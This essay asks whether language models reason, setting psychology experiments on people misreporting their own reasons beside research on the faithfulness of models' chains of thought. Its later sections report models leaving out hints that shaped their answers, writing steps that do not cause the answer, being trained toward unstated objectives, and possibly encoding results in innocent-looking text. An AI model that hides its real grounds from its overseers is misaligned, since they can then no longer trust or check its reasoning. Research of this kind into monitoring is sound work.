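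Two kinds of conditioning can weaken an association. In *extinction*, one thing repeatedly occurs without the other, as when a bell that used to come with food now rings without it. *Counterconditioning* gives something the opposite value, as when a dog gets a shock whenever it tries to leave the yard. If conditioning can directly change a step in thought but reasons cannot, the step is probably an association.

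Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager consider four ways to change what a language model does:

- **More training on text.** A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously". After training on Wikipedia, where that sequence is rare, it will stop. They classify this as extinction.
- **Training on ratings.** A model may tell users "that's a stupid question" until people give such replies low scores. They classify this as counterconditioning.
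- **Changing a setting.** The "temperature" controls how randomly the software picks the next word. Changing it does not target any particular step, so they set it aside, as they would an electrode that makes someone think of food while doing arithmetic.
- **Chatting.** A user gives the model a reason, and the model changes its answer.

The test is whether conditioning is the only thing that works, so the result depends on what happens in conversation. For example, a model might say, as Ruth did, that 397 is not prime because 3 divides it, then withdraw the claim when the user objects, as Omar did, that the digits add up to 19. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager admit that learning within a conversation does not look much like conditioning. A model that reads that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, for instance, can work out that 4 goes with 9.

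But they deny that the user's remark can be the model's reason. People change their minds for a reason only if they believe that reason. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, which do not change during a conversation, so the model cannot come to believe the remark. They also consider whether the remark could work by directing the model's attention. Following Siegel, they hold that attention can be rationally criticized only when an inference controls it, so we would first have to know whether the model infers.

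The argument about weights is not convincing, because people also have beliefs that last only a few minutes, such as that the kettle is on, and these affect their conclusions. Someone with amnesia who cannot form lasting memories can still follow an argument and change their mind. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager themselves count momentary judgments as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs. A model's activations change with what it reads, and if Goldstein and Levinstein are right, those activations can be true or false. They might therefore function as momentary judgments even though the weights stay fixed.

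Fixed weights also fit well with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account. When someone learns that bananas are red, they reach a new conclusion because they have a new premise, while their rule for reasoning with "if" stays the same. Similarly, a model might have a rule fixed in its weights and reach a new conclusion because the conversation contains a new premise. It may well repeat its mistake about 397 in the next conversation, but that would be because it failed to remember the reason it had responded to.

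The withdrawal alone does not prove that the model responded to the reason. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) note in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, so this one might have backed down if the user had merely said "I don't think so". A better test would compare how the model responds to a good reason, a bad one (such as that 397 is an odd number) and mere insistence. A model that backs down in all three cases is not responding to reasons. If it backs down only for good reasons, on many unfamiliar subjects, it passes the test in much the same way as the person who learns about the bananas. It might still have learned from its training text which kinds of remark people usually concede to, and ruling this out would require evidence about its internal workings.

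Even if models only associate, they could still be reasoning if inference is a form of association. Buckner thinks it is, and Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager allow that the distinction between inference and association may not be perfectly sharp.

### Statistical descriptions of what models do

Two papers from 2025 argue that because language models are statistical, they do not really reason. Højer describes a model as a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current text, up to a maximum length. Nothing in the model's design or training objective enforces logic, so answers that look reasoned reflect regularities in the training text. Højer would call this inference in the statistician's sense, generalising from sample data.

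A language model's next word does depend only on the current text, but the same would be true of a program that read the number in a question, carried out trial division and wrote the answer. This description therefore cannot show whether a model performs division. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that models only predict tokens from the fact that they were trained to predict tokens. A training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. Højer is right that nothing in the objective guarantees a logical rule, but training might have produced one anyway.

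Floridi and colleagues discuss *abduction*, which is reasoning from an effect to a cause that would explain it, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. In their illustrative dialogue, a user says that Alice found Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model outputs two explanations, that Bob slipped on the coffee or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and ranks the first as more plausible. They argue that this only looks like abduction. People who see smoke infer a real fire, whereas a model produces the word "fire" because texts often mention the two together. They extend the argument to reasoning models, which also produce their chains of thought by predicting tokens.

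They argue in part that models do not check their explanations against the world. But by their own account, abduction belongs to forming a hypothesis, which is separate from testing it. A detective who works out what probably happened to Bob has performed an abduction before anyone examines the kitchen. Unchecked explanations are less trustworthy, but the model may still have reasoned its way to them.

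The rest of their case concerns the process, which they infer mainly from how models learn and where models fail. They suggest that a model that does better than people on a test may have seen many similar examples. This may explain results on standard exams, but it is less satisfying when a reasoning model solves a mathematical problem nobody had solved before.

### Explanation as evidence of the process

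If the process view is right, explanation methods can provide evidence that a system reasons, but a system doesn't have to be explainable to reason. Millière and Buckner recommend combining controlled tests on new material with interventions inside the network that reveal what causes its answers.

Suppose a network has answered questions about prime numbers for years and nobody has understood how. If researchers then discover that it works out its answers by division, they will have learned that it was reasoning all along. If they instead discover a stored list of answers, they will have explained the network equally well, but they will have learned that it was only looking things up.

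The useful evidence depends on the account of inference. To find a bare inferential transition, researchers would have to show that the logical structure of a network's internal states produces the transition, and that the same rule works when the subject matter changes. On Buckner's account, they would look for a flexible comparison with earlier cases and a confidence signal that affects what the system does. Until someone finds such evidence, a defender of the process view may have to say that nobody knows whether the network reasons.

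## Whether people can state the grounds of their own conclusions

People credit one another with reasoning without evidence about the brain, partly because they can usually say how they reached a conclusion. Świechowski's argument for explainability starts from this ability. If people are often wrong about their own grounds, a strict explainability requirement would exclude much human thought from reasoning, along with the outputs of neural networks.

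### Explanations that leave out the cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which psychologists arranged an influence on people's behaviour, so they knew what had affected it and could compare that with what the people said.

In one experiment, people took electric shocks that grew steadily stronger. The experimenters first gave some of them a dummy pill and said it would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Electric shocks have the same effects, so the experimenters expected these people to blame the pill for their symptoms and tolerate stronger shocks. They accepted four times as much current as people who had only the shocks to blame. When the experimenter asked why, a typical answer was that the person had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 people in the pill group said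 they had blamed the pill for their symptoms. The others typically found the experimenters' theory interesting and thought it was probably true of many people, but not of themselves.

In an older study, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Asked how the idea had come to them, people gave answers such as "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Some participants had first seen him twirl a weight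 on a cord, which does not help people solve the puzzle. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the swinging cord had played no part.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes that produce their responses. In their view, people explain a response by judging what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would. These explanations are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but even then only because the judgment happens to match the real cause.

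### Reasons for choices that nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Including swaps they claimed in later interviews to have noticed, they detected at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

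Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people saw the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it.

The effect also occurs with taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas, and people noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, people noticed no more than half the time.

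Some explanations of the swapped faces cannot have been true. A participant who had picked a blonde woman, but was handed a photograph of a dark-haired one, might say that he chose her for her dark hair. This is a *rationalisation*, a plausible justification that does not describe what caused the conclusion. Other participants described the face they had originally picked, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others.

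Listeners therefore cannot recognise a rationalisation by how it sounds. Johansson and colleagues mention the more radical possibility that people rationalise their real choices too, but the experiment does not establish this, because people's explanations of their real choices could be accurate even if rationalisations sound the same.

Split-brain patients provide the starkest cases of people inventing reasons for their own actions. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, and in most people only the left half controls speech. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga with finding that when the other half starts an action, the speaking half will explain it even without access to the real cause. Such an explanation has to be a rationalisation. The finding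 shows how fluently a brain can invent reasons, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

### Causes of a conclusion and grounds for it

A cause of a conclusion need not be one of its grounds. The swinging cord gave Maier's participants the idea of a pendulum, but their grounds for thinking that a pendulum would work were presumably facts about weights and cords. One participant stated such a ground, saying they had realised that "the cord would swing if I fastened a weight to it". *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptics about introspection expect people to observe the psychological causes of a decision, when what people can observe is the process of deciding.

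The distinction also matters for an experiment on political opinions that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Researchers put high-school students who agreed about busing, the practice of transporting pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration, into groups of three. They added to each group a fourth student who was secretly working for them and argued persistently for the opposite view. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. When asked to recall the opinions they had given a week or two earlier, they remembered, on average, having been against it, although they knew the researchers could check. None of the students reported that the discussion had changed their position, and most said it had broadened their awareness of the issues or supported what they already thought. These students were badly wrong about the history of their opinion, but they could still have been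 right about its grounds, if they now held it because of the arguments they had just heard.

The pill experiment is harder to explain this way. If people reasoned that the pill was making them tremble, so the shocks could not be that bad, a belief about the pill was among their grounds, and nine of the twelve could not report it. But the experimenters inferred this reasoning from how much electric current people accepted, and Nisbett and Wilson allow that some other process may have been at work. If the pill made people braver without any inference, there were no grounds for them to report.

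Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, call Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argue that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. Something like this might explain why Maier's participants didn't mention the hint, since solving a puzzle unaided looks cleverer. But it does not explain why the people who saw the useless hint readily said that a hint had helped them. Adair and Spinner also object to counting it against participants when their explanations match outsiders' guesses, since both groups would give the same explanation if both were right. Critics who reanalysed an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, using statistics they considered more suitable, found clear evidence that people did have access to how they had judged.

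These experiments concern preferences, sudden ideas, shifts of opinion and tolerance of pain, rather than conclusions that people had worked out step by step, as the factor-finder did. The assumption that people who have just done a long division fail to report it only 5% of the time may therefore be about right. Each step of a division produces a number that the person must write down or keep in mind for the next step, so it is hard to finish without having something to report.

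Many participants in the experiments gave false explanations that they sincerely believed, a case Świechowski's argument leaves out. If an output is reasoned only when the reasoner can give its actual grounds, these people were not reasoning, but neither they nor their listeners could tell.

### Experts who have forgotten their reasons

Experts sometimes reach good conclusions without being able to say how. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who realized as he stepped onto a bus that two kinds of transformation were identical, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to the idea. They conclude from many such accounts that problem-solving is almost completely hidden from the solver. However, a mathematician still has to prove such an idea, and the proof states grounds for accepting it. If Poincaré was convinced before he found a proof, he either had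 grounds that he could not yet state or had none.

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) describes how doctors learn explicit reasons for their decisions during training and apply them until the judgments become automatic. Years later, a doctor may be certain about a decision but unable to recall the reasons for it. Peters argues that such a judgment can still rest on a proper weighing of reasons.

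The doctor may still be reasoning, taking the same steps as before but too quickly to notice them. The judgment would then be an inference like the ones Smithies describes. Or practice may have replaced the steps with a direct link from symptoms to treatment, as in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's example of someone who has come to associate "red" with "coloured". The training would then explain why the doctor is reliable, but the doctor would no longer be making the inference. The doctor's inability to state the reasons fits both possibilities equally well.

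Peters contrasts the doctor with a network that has found correlations in data by itself, without socially accepted reasons to guide it. The contrast is weaker for reasoning models, since developers often begin their training with solutions that people wrote out in full. Training in accepted reasons also doesn't guarantee good judgment, since, as Peters concedes, professionals can absorb stereotypes in the same way as sound norms.

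### The argument for an equal standard

Several philosophers conclude that machines should not have to explain themselves any better than people do. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) point out that people have always explained and justified their decisions without knowing anything about the neural networks in their own heads. Such knowledge is therefore unnecessary for giving reasons, and they are tempted to conclude that it is irrelevant.

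In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli makes a similar point about public decisions. When a council bans tall buildings, people ask which considerations persuaded the majority, such as protecting recreational areas, not what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that this kind of explanation should normally be enough when a machine takes over an official's job. It should let people predict the machine's decisions at least as well as officials' reasons let them predict officials' decisions.

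Other writers emphasise how often people get their reasons wrong. According to Peters, Buckner cites choice blindness and other findings to argue that, in an unbiased comparison, people would be rated about as opaque as deep neural networks.

Buckner's argument is hard to combine with Cappelen and Dever's, because theirs relies on people successfully explaining their own conclusions and Buckner's relies on people failing to do so. If people mostly invent their reasons, human explanation is a poor model for machines.

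Cappelen and Dever are right that councillors can give reasons without knowing any neuroscience. Councillors can also state their actual grounds without that knowledge, but whether they have done so depends on what happened in their brains. If a developer's bribe settled the vote, the remark about recreational areas was a rationalisation, however well it justified the ban.

An explanation can accurately predict a system's outputs and still be false. Peters describes a network that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, with a second program to explain its outputs. The second program's explanation is that the network relies on age, but the network actually relies on ethnicity. Age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, so the false explanation still predicts many of the network's outputs correctly.

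The equal-standard argument supports only a conditional claim about what reasoning is. If people can reason without being able to give their grounds, then being unable to give them does not prevent a machine from reasoning. This removes one objection to machines but does not show that any machine reasons, since something may be unable to give grounds because it has none, as when a coin lands heads. Someone who accepts the explainability requirement can also apply it equally to people and machines, and say that many human conclusions are not reasoned either.

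### People who live up to their stated reasons

Peters rejects the equal standard because people tend to regulate themselves to fit the reasons they give. Someone who states a reason takes on a commitment, and others will criticise them for ignoring it. Suppose a recruiter says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience. She will then tend to judge later applicants by their experience, so it can become her reason even if it was not at first. The explanation programs that Peters discusses only approximate a network from outside and cannot change how it decides. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines.

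Follow-up studies of choice blindness offer some support. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they kept choosing the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. Peters also cites a study in which Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false rating as their own. A week later, their attitudes still differed from their original ones, especially if they had given reasons for the false rating.

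These results suggest that people's stated reasons are a useful guide to what they will do next, even when an experimenter's trick led them to the positions they went on to hold. The results do not show that the original choice rested on those reasons, and Peters accepts that a commitment cannot change what caused a past decision. Self-regulation is therefore a reason to trust people's explanations as predictions of their later behaviour. Whether the recruiter reasoned about the first applicant depends on how she reached that decision, not on what she did afterwards.

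A follower of Brandom might answer that reasoning consists in keeping one's commitments consistent over time, so no single decision can show whether someone reasons. On that view the recruiter's later consistency would count in her favour, but a machine's consistency should count too. Unlike the separate explanation programs that Peters has in mind, a language model can write a reason that influences its later answers, though usually only within the same conversation.

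### Three reasons to ask more of models

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone verifies it by other means. They consider the objection that people rationalise too and give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard.

In critical fields, we can check what people say against other evidence, such as official documents and licences. Developers often use a model's chain of thought without any comparable check. This is a good reason to trust a doctor's explanation more than a model's, but it concerns the institutions around the doctor rather than the ability to reason, since someone alone on an island with no documents can still work out when the tide will turn.

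Their second reason is that people are not normally trained to keep what they think separate from what they say. Developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, to pursue objectives that it does not mention in its chain of thought. This weakens Zerilli's case for equal treatment, which relied on the assumption that machines were not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. It also makes a model's written reasons weaker evidence of its grounds, but it does not suggest that the model has none. A model that conceals its real grounds may still be reasoning, as a swindler is when planning a fraud.

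Finally, Barez and colleagues observe that law and morality forbid people to inspect one another's thoughts at will, for example with brain recordings or lie detectors, whereas researchers are free to inspect a model's activations. Researchers can therefore realistically demand that a model's explanation match its computation, which justifies a stricter standard for models than for people. But permission to look inside a system does not change what the system is doing. Allowing brain scans in court, for instance, would not make anyone's past conclusions more or less reasoned.

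### Testing whether reasoning depends on access to grounds

Most of the classic experiments tested whether people could report a cause. To test whether reasoning depends on access to its grounds, psychologists would have to change one of the grounds and see whether the conclusion also changes, both for people who can report that ground and for people who cannot.

The pill experiment could be adapted for this. Partway through the shocks, the experimenter would tell some participants that the pill was a dummy and tell others an irrelevant fact, such as where it was made. Suppose that, among people who say they never thought about the pill, those told it was a dummy become less willing to take strong shocks, but those told the irrelevant fact do not. The first group's willingness would then depend on a belief about the pill much as a conclusion depends on a premise, although they could not say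 so. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's test, based on whether new information can directly change a step, would favour calling this an inference. The announcement might make people think about the pill, so the experimenter would have to question them again and count only those who still denied that it had mattered.

If instead only people who could report the pill's role responded to the news, that would suggest that people need access to their grounds to revise a conclusion when those grounds fail. This result would not be conclusive, because people who pay closer attention might be better at both reporting and revising. The evidence would be stronger if new reasons lost their effect when access was blocked, perhaps by a distracting task, while learned associations kept theirs. Even then, the task might have used up memory that reasoning needs for other purposes.

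A single clear case of people revising a conclusion for a reason they could not report would be strong evidence against the claim that reasoners must be able to state their grounds. A defender of the claim could reply that the revision was not reasoning because the people could not report the reason. But then no experiment on people could count against the claim, and it would be a decision about how to use the word "reasoning".

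## Whether a language model's written steps are the grounds of its answer

It is hard to test whether the reasons people give are the grounds of their answers, but researchers can test this more directly in language models. In a chain of thought, the model writes out the supposed grounds before its answer, so researchers can alter a step, delete it or stop the model halfway, and see whether the answer changes.

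The results are easy to misread because written steps can help a model produce an answer even if their meaning plays no part. Quanta Magazine compares this to a pinball machine, which needs coins to run but doesn't use the words stamped on them. The steps are the grounds of the answer only if the model reaches it because of what the steps mean.

### Why written steps add computing power

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks that pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on another's result must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many successive calculations the network can do before it must output a token. That token becomes part of the input for the next run, so the model can use what it has written in further calculations, starting again from the first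 layer. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation and not just a report of it.

Suppose a model has to start with 3, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by 391, and repeat. The results are 9, 81, 305, 358 and so on, and each depends on the one before. The model may not have enough layers to compute the fiftieth result without writing down the earlier ones. If it writes down every result, it needs only enough layers to compute one step at a time.

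*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that written steps can expand the range of problems a transformer can solve. Without them, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve, where signals pass through a set number of gates however long the input is. With *T* written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens), but much more if it grows in proportion to the length.

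How much a model needs its chain of thought depends on the task. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that erasing the chain does not hurt performance on some tasks, but that on the most serial ones a model without a chain does no better than guessing, regardless of training. In experiments reported in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), written steps brought large gains on highly serial mathematics problems in all three models tested. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) found that models that have to answer in a single pass scored 21 to 38 percentage points lower on questions that need reasoning than on questions that one pass can solve. Building such a model on a network already trained to reason did not help, because the network drew on that training only when it wrote tokens.

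In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate upper limits on how many dependent steps a network can complete in a row without writing anything people can read. They conclude that a longer series has to pass through the written text. But this argument doesn't show that the text states the intermediate results in plain English. A model that needs to pass on the number 305 could write "305" or encode the number in the wording of what looks like small talk.

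### Four conditions for a faithful chain

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what caused the output. Barez and colleagues give four conditions for a chain of thought to be faithful, and illustrate them with a question about the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, calculates √(25 + 144) = 13, adds 5 + 12 + 13 and answers 30 cm.

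1. *Causal relevance*: each step has to make a difference. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and the model would still answer 30, the step is irrelevant.
2. *Causal dependence*: the answer has to come from the steps. Suppose the prompt includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies this line and answers 32 without mentioning the hint. The written steps are then not the real reason for the answer.
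3. *Completeness*: the chain has to include every critical cause of the answer, though not every multiplication in the network. A chain that leaves out the hint is incomplete.
4. *Soundness*: the steps have to meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logical correctness.

Soundness does not really belong on this list. A person who makes a mistake in a long division and then reports exactly what they did gives a faithful account of bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is "not a strict requirement", since a model can reason incorrectly, but they then call the four conditions jointly necessary.

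The triangle is also an example of an unfaithful chain. A model may miscalculate the third side as 16 and then write that it will add "the hypotenuse length of 13". Anyone who followed the written steps would get 33, but the model gets 30, so it must have obtained the 13 in some way it did not write down.

### Hints that the chain leaves out

The best-known tests of faithfulness put a hint in the prompt and check whether it appears in the model's written steps. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

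Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When adding a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

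*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A model that doesn't mention a hint it used has left out a cause of its answer, but the hint need not be one of the grounds. Like Maier's swinging cord, it might only lead the model to consider an option for which the model then finds reasons. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) similarly argue that many chains of thought that omit the hint are incomplete rather than false.

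They first confirmed the usual result with three small models, whose chains left out the hint in at least 80% of the relevant cases. They then separated the hint's direct influence on the answer from its influence through the chain. Let *x* be the plain question and *x*ₕ the same question with the hint, let *c* and *c*ₕ be the chains that the model writes for each, and let *p* be the probability that it gives the hinted answer. Then

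direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with a probability of 10% when it sees the question without the hint, along with the chain of thought it wrote for that question. If the researchers add the hint but keep this chain, and the probability rises to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If they instead leave out the hint but use the chain the model wrote with the hint, and the probability rises to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 percentage points.

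When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in every small model and on every set of questions. Some of the hint's influence on the answer therefore passed through the written steps, even though they did not mention the professor. When the hint was in the metadata, which reveals the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger, as one would expect if the model had taken the answer and then justified it.

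An indirect effect does not prove that the chain gives the model's grounds. A model can work backwards from a hint, as researchers observed on a cosine problem, and write whatever steps lead to the hinted answer. Those steps would push a later reader, including the model itself, towards the answer, but they would not be why the model first favoured it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. For one model, the probability that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as evidence that the model usually relies on the hint in a way it could report, but only sometimes has room to report it. However, a model that randomly mentioned the hint in 13% of its chains would mention it at least once in 16 chains about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). They reply that if mentions were random, the probability of at least one mention should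 also have risen with more chains for the other kinds of hint, where it stayed nearly flat. But it would also stay nearly flat if the model almost never mentioned those hints.

The hint tests therefore show that chains often leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers have to change the steps a chain does include to find out whether those steps affect the answer.

### Changing and cutting the steps

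Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, scored individual steps in eleven models. They made small changes to the numbers in a step and asked for the answer straight away. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the answer needed the step, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too, to see whether the step could lead the model to the answer without their help. The score averages the two effects:

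score = ½ (|*p*₁ − *p*₀| + |*q*₁ − *q*₀|).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of the model's original answer with the original step and with the changed one, when the earlier steps are intact. *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the corresponding probabilities when the earlier steps contain changes. If changing a step lowers the probability from 95% to 90% in the first case and from 60% to 20% in the second, the step's score is ½ (0.05 + 0.40), or 0.225.

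On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by the open model Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps *decorative*. When they deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps in one large model's chains, the model still solved most of the problems it had solved before, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced its accuracy. Some decorative steps looked like careful checking. After the researchers inserted wrong numbers earlier in a chain, a model could still give the wrong answer even when the chain contained a correct check.

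A step can score low and still have played a part in the reasoning. The factor-finder tried six smaller primes before reaching 17. Changing the remainder in one of those failed divisions, or deleting them all once "17 × 23 = 391" is written, would not change the answer. But the factor-finder tried 17 because it had ruled out the smaller primes. The test measures a step's effect on the answer the model gives immediately, so it can miss steps that guided the search.

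Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually rose in one jump. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. This jump came 43% to 68% of the way through the chain, depending on the type of problem. In a model from Google's Gemma family, it came after only 13% to 23%. The models often wrote further checks or doubts after the jump, but these hardly affected the answer.

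They then corrupted numbers on either side of this point in gpt-oss-20b's chains for hard competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no influence on the answer. This seems too strong, because in their own results corrupting half the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. The model must still have been using that text. The original rechecking may have left the answer unchanged because it confirmed the answer, as a person's second look at a correct sum usually does.

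Before the jump, the text clearly mattered. Some chains included confident guesses that the model later dropped. But Scalena and colleagues left out problems that the model could solve without a chain, so their results do not show how often the steps matter in general.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Whether a language model's written steps are the grounds of its answer seems to depend largely on how hard the question is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, inserted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems.

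These figures alone do not show the effect of difficulty, because the errors in the mathematics problems were numerical and the others were verbal. Jia and Mu therefore also tested verbal errors in grade-school mathematics and numerical errors in a harder arithmetic task. The verbal errors carried through to the answer in only 6.5% of cases and the numerical errors in 64.5%, so the difficulty of the task mattered far more than the kind of error.

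Cases where the model did *not* follow the error are harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the text, or it may have read the text and corrected the error, as a good reasoner should. Jia and Mu used another language model to tell these cases apart, but the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording of its instructions. So the high rate of following errors on hard problems shows that the text influenced the answer, but the low rate on easy mathematics does not prove that the text had no influence.

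In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) approached the same question by comparing the text of a chain of thought with the answer the model would already give. They made the model answer immediately at many points in each chain. They also trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's activations, and had a second language model read the text so far and judge whether that text had reached an answer.

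On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1's final answer was predictable almost from the start, long before a reader of the text could tell what it would be. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions were much less accurate at first and improved at about the same rate as the reader's. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch between these rates as 0.417 for the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 for the science questions. The two sets of questions differed less for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, with mismatches of 0.435 and 0.227.

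Forecasting looks more like the easy case. On 67% of the questions in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model gave the same answer when it had to predict immediately as it usually gave after reasoning. The written steps mostly increased its confidence in an answer it already favoured.

When a model's answer is fixed before it writes any steps, those steps are not the grounds for the answer. The answer may still have grounds, because the model may have reached it by steps inside the network.

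### Dots and swapped steps

If a model uses the content of its written steps, meaningless text should not work as well in their place. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether the extra computing time alone explained the benefit of the steps by replacing them with rows of dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that the commercial models of the time did no better with dots than when they answered immediately. But it also showed that dots could match written steps on certain tasks.

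Newer models can benefit from meaningless filler, such as dots, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) added filler between the question and the answer, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%.

Dots let a network do more calculations in parallel, but they cannot carry a result back to its first layer, because a dot is the same whatever the network has computed. So dots cannot replace written results in a long series of dependent steps. Accordingly, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* predicts that dots will not let a transformer solve problems beyond the reach of fixed-depth circuits. For ordinary chains of thought, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found that the content of the steps mattered, not their length.

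In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training on text that looks meaningful but concerns the wrong problem. They trained small transformers of about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search program solved each maze and recorded the cells it considered. One transformer learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its record and the correct path. Another learned from the same mazes and paths, but with the records swapped so that each described the search of an unrelated maze. A third learned without records.

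On new mazes of the same type, the transformer trained on correct records found a valid path 79.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the one trained on swapped records and 10.0% for the one trained without records. The transformer trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record. So its intermediate text greatly improved its results even though the text didn't describe a search of the given maze.

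*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-authored by Kambhampati, found a limit to this. The researchers trained even smaller models, with 124 million weights, on arithmetic word problems. A typical task is to calculate the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees there and facts about each manatee's organs. A program could check whether every written step used the right quantities.

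| Training steps | All problems within the training range | Problems with 15 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% |

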